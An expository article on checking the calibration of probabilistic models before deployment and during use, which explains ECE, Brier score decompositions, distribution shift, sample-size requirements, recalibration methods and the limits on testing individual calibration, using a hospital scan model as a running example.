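# Checking model calibration once before deployment and continuously during use, under distribution shift

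## What is calibration, and what are the two ways of checking it?

Many statistical and machine-learning models report probabilities. A weather model might give a 70% chance of rain, and an image classifier might label a photograph as a cat with 92% confidence. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% probability are correct. The concept comes from meteorology and statistics, and it matters wherever people act on the probability itself, such as when a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy or an airline decides whether to cancel a flight.

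People who deploy a model can check its calibration once, before use, on a sample of cases whose true answers they know. Or they can keep checking it during use, either one output at a time or over the whole run of outputs. The choice matters mainly because the cases that arise in use often differ from the sample, which is called distribution shift.

A hospital might use a model that reads a medical scan and gives a probability that the patient has a certain disease. A biopsy shows whether the patient has it, but the result arrives weeks later. The probability is the model's *confidence*, the biopsy result is the *outcome*, and scans with a biopsy result are *labelled* data.

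### The definition

A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, the events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time in the long run. One attraction of this criterion was that it needs only the forecasts and the events, so nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday is. Dawid's examples concern the weather in Denver, but in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid recalls that the paper came out of twice-yearly meetings between statisticians at University College London and eminent doctors at the Royal College of Physicians.

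In symbols, let X be the input (a scan), f(X) the probability that the model gives it, and Y the outcome, 1 if the biopsy finds disease and 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average outcome among all cases given the same probability. When outcomes are 0 or 1, this is the fraction with disease. The equation has to hold at every probability the model gives. For models that choose among many answers, the usual version considers only the top choice, in which case Y is 1 if that choice is right and f(X) is the model's confidence in it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

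The condition is weaker than it looks because it groups cases by the probability they received. A group at 30% may contain one patient whose real risk is 5% and another whose real risk is 55%. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated predictors can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain, because each averages over a different set of days.

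Calibration does provide a number that one can act on. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9, so carrying the umbrella minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold directly to the forecast. The hospital faces the same kind of decision when it weighs the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed disease.

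### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram plots the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the model predicted, and a point above it means the event happened more often. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) includes an illustrative curve in which events given a probability of 0.5 happened about 57% of the time, so the probability was somewhat too low.

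Most models produce probabilities, such as 0.4137, that hardly ever occur twice. The diagram therefore groups them into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and shows one point per bin. The choice of bins can drastically change the picture. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this by plotting one summer of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins.

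Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the scan model uses only three values and that biopsies have come back for twenty patients.

| Probability given | Scans | Disease found | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |

On the diagram, the first point is on the diagonal and the other two are 20 percentage points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each group weighted by its share of the cases.

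ECE = (10/20) × 0 + (5/20) × 0.20 + (5/20) × 0.20 = 0.10

The model's probabilities are, on average, ten percentage points away from the frequencies. The general definition of expected calibration error is E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |, and the sum over bins estimates it. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that in many practical cases no sample is enough to determine the true value. Naeini and colleagues introduced the measure under this name, with ten bins.

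Three years later, Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure of calibration and found, to their surprise, that newer neural networks were less well calibrated than older ones. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network, with five layers, had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network classified more of the photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

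### Calibration is not accuracy

So accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. The opposite case is easier to construct. Five of the twenty patients in the table have the disease. A model that ignores the scans and gives everyone 25% has a single group, and its prediction matches the frequency in that group, so its ECE is exactly zero. The model is still useless, because it gives a doctor no reason to biopsy one patient rather than another. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives a starker example, with two calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always announces 50%, while the other uses a crystal ball to announce 100% or 0% and is never wrong.

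A measure that separates the two is much older than ECE. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), at a time when meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

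A perfect score is 0, which the crystal ball gets, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the table of scans, a patient who was given an 80% chance of disease and has it adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who was given 80% and is healthy adds 0.64. The average over all twenty patients is 0.165. The model that gives everyone 25% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875, which is rightly worse than the miscalibrated model's 0.165.

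The score is useful here mainly because it can be written as the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, as Foster and Hart (2022) do in *Calibeating*. The calibration part resembles ECE with squared gaps, and for the table it is (5/20) × 0.04 + (5/20) × 0.04 = 0.02. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each group, here 0.145. It is small when almost all the patients in each group are sick or almost all are healthy. Foster and Hart treat low refinement scores as the mark of expertise because they depend on how well the forecaster sorts the cases, not on the probability assigned to each group.

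If the hospital changed its 40% predictions to 20% and its 80% predictions to 60%, the calibration part of the score would drop to zero and the refinement part would stay at 0.145, so the whole score would fall to 0.145. Adjusting the reported probabilities in this way, with labelled data and without retraining the model, is called *recalibration*.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use a division into three, of a kind that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1973:

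Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, 0.1875 in the table, and depends only on the patients. Discrimination, 0.0425, is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart. The terms combine to give the total score: 0.02 − 0.0425 + 0.1875 = 0.165. The uncertainty term matters when comparing two hospitals. Where only 2% of patients have the disease, a forecast of 2% for everyone scores 0.0196, which looks very good even though the forecast doesn't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

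Choosing a model by ECE alone can mean choosing a weaker one. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from large collections of decision trees, compares several interpretable models. The one with the lowest ECE, DFT, had much worse Brier scores and was less accurate. Its ECE was low because its probabilities, which averaged 0.72, were low enough to match its 72% accuracy. The paper's own method had an average probability of 0.91 and was right 86% of the time.

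### Calibrated on which cases?

All the figures so far for the scan model come from one group of twenty patients. If the model that gives everyone 25% is used in a screening programme where 2% of people have the disease, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.23, even though the model hasn't changed. Calibration is a relation between a model and a distribution, meaning a population of inputs together with their outcomes, so a model can only be called calibrated for a specified population.

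The usual notation for expected calibration error, ECE(f), omits the distribution on which the error depends. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) use this notation in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* but note the omission. Gopalan and Hu include the distribution as a second argument, beside the model. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) studies this dependence, distinguishing a model's ECE on its training data from its ECE on the test distribution.

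The same choice includes how finely to divide the population. Suppose that patients given a 30% risk of disease turn out to have it 20% of the time at one hospital and 40% of the time at another, with equally many such patients at each. The model is perfectly calibrated at 30% when the two hospitals are pooled, but not at either hospital alone. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of a model that reads tissue images from several centres, computes calibration separately on each held-out part of the data before averaging, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the data are pooled. Gopalan and Hu raise a similar worry about patients with a particular medical history who are too few to change the overall figure much, so a doctor would have no reason to trust the model for them.

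The *reference distribution* is the population from which the testers draw their sample. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that population and the data the model receives in use. There are three kinds of shift, depending on which part of the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each outcome given the input does not. Say the scan model also receives the patient's age, and the hospital begins to scan more old people. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the true risk is 20% for the younger ones and 40% for the older ones. The model was calibrated when there were equal numbers of each. If there are now three older patients for every younger one, the outcome's frequency among all these patients rises to 35%, even though no individual's risk has changed.

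In *label shift*, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of scans from diseased patients and 20% of scans from healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of having it. In a screening programme where one person in ten has the disease, 8 of every 100 people have both the disease and the shadow, and 18 have the shadow but not the disease, so a person with the shadow has an 8 in 26 chance of having the disease, or about 31%. A model trained in the clinic will greatly overestimate the risk of disease in the screening programme.

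In *concept shift*, the chance of an outcome changes for the same input. Pathologists might adopt a broader definition of the disease, so more biopsies come back positive. The patients and scans are the same, but a scan that used to indicate a 30% chance of disease now indicates a 40% chance. Moving a model to a new hospital can bring several kinds of shift at once, with older patients, more disease and different laboratory practices.

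### Checking once and checking during use

Dawid remarks that a weather forecaster makes a new forecast each day, knowing how the previous day turned out, rather than issuing a year's forecasts all at once. The scan model's makers, by contrast, fix f before use, and the model receives no biopsy results unless someone arranges it.

*Offline characterisation* measures the calibration of such a model once, before use, on a labelled sample from the reference distribution. The hospital picks a population, for instance adults scanned at its three sites during one year, waits for the biopsies, and computes the reliability diagram, the ECE and the Brier score. A check's *scope* is the set of inputs, groups and periods it gives information about. Here the scope is those adults at those sites in that year. To draw conclusions about next year's patients, the hospital must also assume that they are similar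 to the patients in the sample.

*Runtime monitoring* is checking during use. One form, the *per-output check*, tests a single output before anyone relies on it. One biopsy result is either positive or negative and cannot show a frequency, so the test has to measure something else, typically how unusual the scan is compared with those in the offline sample. This helps show whether the patient resembles the cases the hospital already measured. If not, a doctor can set the model's probability aside.

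A *stream monitor* accumulates evidence over many outputs and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the stream as a whole no longer behaves as expected from the offline study. Some stream monitors use only the scans and the probabilities, which are available immediately. Others use the biopsy results, which arrive later, to compare probabilities with outcomes. This comparison is the only direct evidence about calibration.

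A hospital needs both a per-output check and a stream monitor, because each can miss faults that the other catches. If a child's scan is sent by mistake to a model built for adults, a per-output check may well catch it, but a stream monitor will hardly register one odd case among thousands. If a scanner slowly loses contrast over several months, each scan looks ordinary enough to pass the per-output check, and the fault shows only in the accumulated drift, which a stream monitor tracks.

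The stream monitor covers more, but it takes time to detect a shift. The *detection delay* is the number of outputs, or the time, between a shift and the alarm. When outcomes arrive late, the delay is at least as long as the wait for them. Suppose biopsies take six weeks and the pathologists change their definition of the disease for all scans from Monday onwards. A monitor that relies on biopsy results will have no evidence of the change for the first six weeks, and doctors will go on using the old probabilities during that time.

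## What can one offline study establish?

An offline study of the scan model can support a statement of this form: with a stated probability, usually 95%, the model's calibration error on the reference distribution is no larger than some number b. Write P for the reference distribution, Δ for the chosen measure of calibration error, and δ for the accepted chance of being wrong. The statement is then

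Pr( Δ(f, P) ≤ b ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The model and the population are fixed, so the probability comes only from the random draw of the sample. If many hospitals each drew a sample from the same population and computed b in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a true statement. A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds for every P, which is useful because nobody knows P.

The cases in the sample must be independent draws from P. The result applies to later patients only if they also come from P, which may not be true under distribution shift. The developers must also have finalized the model without using these cases. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, deliberately violated this last condition with an image classifier that had overfitted its training photographs. The estimated calibration error fell as they put more of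 those photographs in the evaluation sample, and it was very close to zero when the sample contained only training photographs.

### How many outcomes does one band need?

The easiest thing to establish is the true frequency in a single band of confidence, for instance among all scans with a reported probability near 90%. If N patients in the band have biopsy results and the true frequency is p, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. To pin the frequency down to within w, the hospital therefore needs

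N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w².

For w = 0.02 and p = 0.9, this is 3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 outcomes. For p = 0.5 it is 2,401, because outcomes vary most when the chances are even. Halving the margin to one percentage point quadruples both numbers.

These outcomes must all fall in the band. If one scan in twenty gets a probability near 90%, the hospital needs biopsies from about 17,280 patients to collect 864 in that band. The 95% confidence level also applies to each band separately. With ten bands and separate samples in each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 40%. A simple remedy is to allow each band a tenth of the 5% risk, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and roughly doubles the counts, to about 1,770 and 4,920 per band.

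The twenty patients in the earlier table are far too few by this standard. In the 80% group, three of five patients had the disease, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true frequency. Even if the true frequency were exactly 80%, a group of five would have three or fewer cases about 26% of the time.

### Why is ECE hard to estimate?

The ECE of that table was 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same three probabilities to the same numbers of patients would have an average ECE of about 0.11 by chance. The measured ECE is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

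ECE is biased upward because its formula takes absolute values. Chance pushes some observed frequencies up and others down, but ECE counts both as error, so they never cancel. The bias shrinks when each bin holds more outcomes, so dividing the same outcomes into more bins increases it. If 1,000 outcomes fill ten bins evenly, chance alone can give a calibrated model an average ECE of up to about 4 percentage points. With forty bins, this rises to about 8.

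Binning can also bias the ECE estimate downward, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the patients in the 30–40% bin get a probability of 32% and have a true frequency of 22%, while the other half get 38% and have a true frequency of 48%. Each probability is wrong by ten points, but the average probability and frequency are both 35%, so the bin shows no gap. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, note that binning provably underestimates ECE for models with continuous outputs. Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but contain fewer outcomes, which makes the first bias worse. An ECE of 3% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and outcomes.

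Even a very large sample doesn't solve both problems for a model with continuous outputs. Suppose the scan model gives every patient a slightly different probability close to 50%. In one population, a coin toss decides whether each patient has the disease, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, all patients given the same value have the same outcome, but the outcomes follow no pattern from one value to the next. For example, everyone given 0.500173 has the disease and nobody given 0.500174 has it. The disease frequency at each value is then 0 or 1, and the ECE is about 0.5. As long as no value occurs twice, samples from the two populations look the same. This is why Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, call the unbinned ECE of a sample "typically meaningless".

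*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for the miscalibration curve, which is the gap between true frequency and reported probability at each value. The proof assumes only that the curve is continuous. Under that assumption, a test that wrongly rejects calibrated models at most 5% of the time will, in the worst case, miss a model with an ECE of 0.1 or more at least 95% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting 5% of models at random.

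Rossellini and colleagues show that this limits any procedure with a distribution-free guarantee of low ECE, meaning one that holds for every P. Unless the outcomes are nearly deterministic, the procedure must usually return a model that gives at most n² different values to most cases, where n is the sample size. This rules out unmodified logistic regression and most unmodified neural networks, but allows models that report a limited set of values, including one that gives everyone the base rate.

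### Measures that are testable and measures that are actionable

A measure could ignore lists like the patternless one, which no doctor would know or use. Such a measure might be easier to estimate, but it could also ignore errors that matter. To describe this tension, Rossellini and colleagues call a measure *testable* if a finite sample can reliably show whether it is small, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees that people who act on the probabilities lose little by doing so.

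ECE is actionable. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the reported probability reaches a threshold, and this threshold would be the right one for a calibrated model, given the losses from needless biopsies and missed disease. Then no adjustment of the probabilities could reduce the doctor's expected loss by more than the ECE. However, ECE is not testable for continuous outputs.

*Distance from calibration*, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the smallest average change in a model's predicted probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated. One can estimate it from n outcomes with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Gopalan and Hu point out that it also changes only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly, whereas ECE can jump.

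Rossellini and colleagues argue against distance from calibration with an example that can be put in hospital terms. Suppose 75% of a group of referred patients have the disease and the model gives everyone 75%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now change its outputs slightly, so that healthy patients get 75.1% and sick patients get 74.9%. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, because setting everyone back to 75% would restore perfect calibration. But a doctor who biopsies patients above a 75% threshold will now biopsy all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

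The loss in this example is 0.75 for each needless biopsy and 0.25 for each missed case. The altered model leads to an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8. The original model led to biopsying everyone, which has half that expected loss. Someone who understood the altered outputs could reverse the rule and reduce the loss to zero.

Rossellini and colleagues propose *Cutoff Calibration Error* as a compromise. Instead of looking at each probability separately, it looks at intervals of probabilities:

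Cutoff error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of | E[ (Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I} ] |.

The last factor is 1 for patients whose probability lies in the interval and 0 for everyone else. In the table of twenty scans, the 40% and 80% groups each had one case of disease fewer than predicted. An interval that covers both groups has two cases too few among twenty patients, so the cutoff error is 0.10, the same as the ECE. If the 40% group had one case too many instead, the two errors would cancel in that interval. The cutoff error would then be 0.05, while the ECE would still be 0.10.

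| Measure | Value for the altered model | Can a sample estimate it for continuous outputs? | What a small value guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.376 | No | Little to gain from any adjustment of the probabilities |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.001 | Yes | No such protection for threshold decisions |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.188 | Yes | Little to gain from any adjustment that keeps higher probabilities at least as high as lower ones |

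The restriction in the last row seems reasonable for most decisions. It excludes rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The possible gain from the remaining adjustments is at most twice the cutoff error.

Although the cutoff error is testable, a tight guarantee requires a large sample. With probability 1 − δ, the cutoff error measured on n outcomes lies within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of its true value. At 95%, the margin is about 0.22 for 10,000 outcomes, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1.26 million. The constant 20 comes from a proof that covers every possible distribution. The typical sampling error is probably much smaller, but a hospital that wants a formal guarantee has to use the formula as it stands.

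Hu and colleagues study a minimal test of calibration, which distinguishes a perfectly calibrated model from one that is at least ε away. When ε is measured by a version of distance from calibration, about 1/ε² outcomes are sufficient and necessary, up to a constant factor. For some binned and smoothed variants of ECE, the same test needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 outcomes. At ε = 0.02, 1/ε^2.5 is about seven times 1/ε².

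Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) argues that cutoff error protects only against the restricted adjustments. Raising it to a power of 2/3 or less extends the protection to all adjustments, but the estimation error then shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3). The paper instead proposes Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, which is both testable and fully actionable. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that its measure, rankECE, also has both properties. For a hospital that acts on a few fixed thresholds, cutoff error already covers the decisions that matter, and it is simple to explain.

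### Assuming that the curve is smooth

Another way around the impossibility is to assume that patients with nearly equal predicted probabilities have nearly equal miscalibration. The simplest such assumption limits the slope of the miscalibration curve to at most L. Adding L times the bin width to any bound on the binned error then gives a bound on the true ECE, as in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). With L = 1, bins of width 0.1 add ten percentage points to the bound, which is more than most people would accept, and bins of width 0.02 add two.

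*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives an upper bound on ECE under a weaker assumption, that the calibration curve has bounded variation. This limits the curve's total rise and fall but allows jumps. The paper also shows how to avoid the assumption by modifying the classifier slightly, which makes its calibration error easier to bound and leaves its classification performance essentially unchanged.

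Lee and colleagues work out how much error a test can detect under a family of smoothness conditions. Their parameter s describes how smooth the curve is, and s = 1 corresponds to a limited slope. For a model that chooses among K classes and reports a probability for each, the smallest ECE that any test can reliably detect with n outcomes is of the order

n^( −2s / (4s + K − 1) ).

For a yes-or-no model with s = 1, the smallest detectable error scales as n^(−2/5), so detecting an error half as large takes about 5.7 times as many outcomes. For ten classes, it scales as n^(−2/13), and detecting an error half as large takes about 90 times as many. Checking a whole list of probabilities is therefore much harder than checking only the confidence in the top choice.

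Their test, T-Cal, reaches this limit. It takes the squared gap in each bin and subtracts the part due to chance. Let u be a patient's outcome minus the reported probability. In a bin with N patients, the squared gap is (Σu)²/N². Expanding the square gives products of different patients' errors, which average to zero if the model is calibrated, and the square of each patient's error, which is always positive. T-Cal subtracts the squared errors, which contribute Σu²/N². For the twenty scans, the uncorrected sum over bins is 0.02, the calibration part of the Brier score computed earlier. The corrected value is −0.0085, so the apparent miscalibration is gone.

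The correction can be essential. Lee and colleagues construct a case where, with a large enough sample, the uncorrected estimate is on average no higher for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one.

The best number of bins grows with the sample size. For a yes-or-no model with smoothness s = 1 and 10,000 outcomes, the formula gives 39 bins, whereas many studies use 15 regardless of sample size. Since nobody knows s in practice, an adaptive version of the test tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and tightens the threshold to account for the repeated testing. Smoothness affects this version's ability to detect miscalibration but not its control of false rejections.

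The results of such tests on real image classifiers don't always match a ranking by ECE. Lee and colleagues recalibrated one network in several ways and tested each version on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-100. The tests rejected a version with a measured ECE of 1.57% but not one with 1.84%. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because the first version had only a few output values and needed a different test. Even so, a gap of 0.27 percentage points in ECE on 8,000 photographs is a weak reason to prefer one model to another.

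A test can only reject calibration or fail to reject it, and it can fail to reject because the sample is small. A confidence interval is more useful. Sun and colleagues construct one for the squared calibration error, E[(E[Y | f(X)] − f(X))²], from nearly the same corrected estimate. The estimate's random error shrinks roughly like 1/√n if the model is miscalibrated, but faster if it is calibrated. Their interval accounts for both cases and for squared error never being negative. It also requires a smooth curve, a number of bins that grows at a suitable rate, and a large sample, since its stated coverage is exact only in the limit, but it performed well in simulations with as few as 100 cases.

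Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times to see how much an estimate varies, contained the true value much less often than they should when the calibration error was small. The two methods led to different conclusions about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. The square root of the estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. The new interval doesn't show that the model is calibrated. The hospital can use its upper end, which shows that the data are still compatible with an error of about 8%.

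Sun and colleagues also tested four older open-weight language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics, using the confidence each model stated in words. Three had binned ECEs that look high (13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%), but none was significantly miscalibrated. The 100 questions were split into 20 bins, so each bin held an average of five, as few as the hospital's 80% group.

### Recalibration and its guarantees

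If the study does find miscalibration, the hospital can recalibrate the model. Four methods are common.

*Temperature scaling* divides the model's internal scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no model, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%). *Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's forecasts. It has an intercept as well as a slope, so it can also correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

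*Isotonic regression* finds the step function that best fits the observed outcomes without ever decreasing. If 30% of patients given a 40% probability had the disease, and 20% of an equal number given 50% had it, the method would pool the two groups and give both 25%. *Histogram binning* sorts patients into bins by their original probability and gives everyone in a bin the disease frequency observed in that bin.

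These corrections can be large. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a DenseNet40 network had a calibration error of 20.4% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced it to 5.2%, with a 90% interval from 4.3% to 6.0%, so calibration clearly improved but some miscalibration remained. Matrix scaling, a related method with many more parameters, raised the error to 38.3%.

Good calibration can be guaranteed in advance only for a method that merges values. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method that maps different probabilities to different probabilities can be distribution-free calibrated, even with unlimited data. This result covers temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Under these methods, two patients with different values still have different values afterwards, so a guarantee for the new values would require knowing the true frequency at every old value. As with the patternless list, no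 sample can provide that when the values hardly ever repeat.

| Method | What it fits | Distribution-free guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | None |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | None |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never decreases | Cutoff error shrinks like 1/√n |
| Histogram binning | One frequency per bin | The gap in every bin shrinks like √(B/n), for B equally filled bins, up to a logarithm |

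Platt scaling also assumes a logistic curve, and the true curve may not have that shape. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with only four possible forecasts, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which the method leaves the model miscalibrated however much data it gets. They also describe a modified version whose cutoff error goes to zero as the data grows.

For histogram binning, the guarantee gives an explicit number. Gupta and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true frequency in every one of B bins differs from the observed one by at most

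√( 2V ln(3B/α) / N ) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N,

where N is the number of outcomes in the bin and V is their observed variance. With ten bins, 95% probability and a margin of two points, this requires about 4,600 outcomes in a bin where the frequency is near 90%, and about 9,800 where it is near 50%. The earlier formula gave 864 and 2,401. The higher numbers cover all ten bins together and don't depend on the normal approximation. The bins themselves must come from separate data, and Gupta and colleagues suggest using a small part of the sample to place them so that each receives about the same number of patients.

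The guarantee requires coarser predictions. A model with ten bins can output only ten values, so it gives all patients in a bin the same prediction, and the refinement part of its Brier score may get worse.

A method without an advance guarantee can still produce a well-calibrated model, and the hospital can check this afterwards with fresh outcomes. In the procedure Rossellini and colleagues describe, the hospital fits the model on half the data, using any method, and estimates its cutoff error on the other half. If the estimate plus its margin is below the limit, the hospital keeps the model. Otherwise, it falls back on the base rate. The split is essential because testing the model on the outcomes used to fit it would make the result look too good.

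A guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will pass a strict test. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lee and colleagues used 10,000 images to recalibrate three networks by histogram binning and 40,000 to test them. The test rejected all three, including one with an ECE of only 0.46%. With 15 bins, each bin's frequency came from about 670 recalibration images, so errors of about a percentage point were to be expected, and 40,000 images are enough to detect them. An error of half a point is harmless for most uses, so a useful study tests whether the error is below a tolerable limit rather than whether it is exactly zero.

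### Calibration within groups

All of these results concern the population as a whole, so they would not reveal the errors at the two hospitals in the earlier example. The hospital can repeat the study in each of a few chosen groups, but the number of patients needed grows quickly. If a group makes up 5% of patients and a tenth of its members get a probability near 90%, then collecting 864 outcomes for that one band takes about 172,800 patients.

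*Multicalibration* requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, as women, smokers and people over 70 do. To measure it, researchers usually compute the ECE within each group, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and take the largest result.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that learning a predictor with a multicalibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε³ outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, when the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, a target error of 0.02 requires 125,000 outcomes for multicalibration and 2,500 for plain calibration, and halving the target multiplies those numbers by eight and four, respectively. The best previous lower bound for all predictors, including randomized ones, was 1/ε², which left open the possibility that multicalibration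 would require almost no extra outcomes.

Plain calibration needs fewer outcomes because predicting the base rate for everyone is enough, and estimating one average takes about 1/ε² outcomes. With a well-chosen list of groups, the base rate is no longer enough. The proof uses about 1/ε types of patient, whose risk rises from one type to the next, and a fairly short list of groups. Any predictor that is calibrated in all the groups must get the risk of nearly every type right. That means estimating about 1/ε separate frequencies, each of which takes about 1/ε² outcomes.

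This is a worst case, and it concerns learning a predictor, which is harder than checking an existing one. If the list of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the rate returns to 1/ε², because one can divide the patients by the exact combination of groups they belong to and estimate one frequency for each combination. But ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and the number of outcomes needed may grow in proportion to the number of combinations.

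Multicalibration error weights each group by its population share, so it can also be small when a small group is badly miscalibrated. A group that makes up 1% of patients can add at most 0.01 to the measure, even if every probability in it is completely wrong. A bound of 0.02 therefore does not limit miscalibration in any group smaller than 2% of the population.

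## Can a single output be checked for calibration?

A single output cannot be checked for calibration, because one outcome is consistent with almost any probability. Suppose the scan model gives a patient a 30% chance of disease and the biopsy comes back positive. The 30% may have been right, since three in ten such patients should be sick, or it may have been far too low. From one positive result, the exact 95% confidence interval for the patient's risk runs from 2.5% to 100%.

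Calibration as defined so far doesn't apply to one patient, because it compares a probability with a frequency in a group. Checking a single output requires a stronger property. Let π(x) be the true chance of disease for patients with input x. A model is *individually calibrated* if f(x) = π(x) for essentially every x. A patient with a true risk of 5% would then have to get 5%, and could not share a figure of 30% with someone whose risk is 55%. The hospital might hope to verify this property using its thousands of outcomes from other patients.

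### A proof with coins

If every patient in a population has a 30% risk of disease, a model that gives everyone 30% is correct for each of them. In a second population, a coin that lands heads 30% of the time is tossed once for every possible scan before the first patient arrives. Patients whose scan came up heads have the disease, and all the others are healthy. Every true risk is now 0% or 100%, so the same model is wrong by 30 or 70 percentage points for every patient.

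The hospital collects 10,000 scans with biopsy results, no two scans alike. In both populations, each outcome is a separate draw with a 30% chance of disease. The populations differ only in when the draw took place, which the data don't show. If a test passes the model 95% of the time in the original population, it therefore also passes it 95% of the time in the changed one, averaged over all possible coin tosses. For at least one set of tosses, the pass rate must be at least 95%, so in that population the test usually passes a model that is wrong about every patient. The same result holds when patients' risks differ, using a coin with bias π(x) for each scan x.

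In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) proved a limit on testing predicted probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes. They assume that inputs are unlikely to repeat because each has a probability below 1/(10n²), where n is the number of outcomes. For 10,000 outcomes, that is one in a billion. Under this assumption, no test can pass a perfectly correct model more than two-thirds of the time and also pass a badly wrong one less than one-third of the time. For a model that gives everyone 30%, "badly wrong" means an average error above 15 percentage points.

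*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a similar result for numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure. No training method can therefore guarantee individual calibration, because a method with such a guarantee would amount to a test. The paper also shows that no test can verify calibration in every group above a minimum size, even if that minimum is nearly half the population. For example, healthy patients make up about 70% of the coin population, and the model gives all of them 30%.

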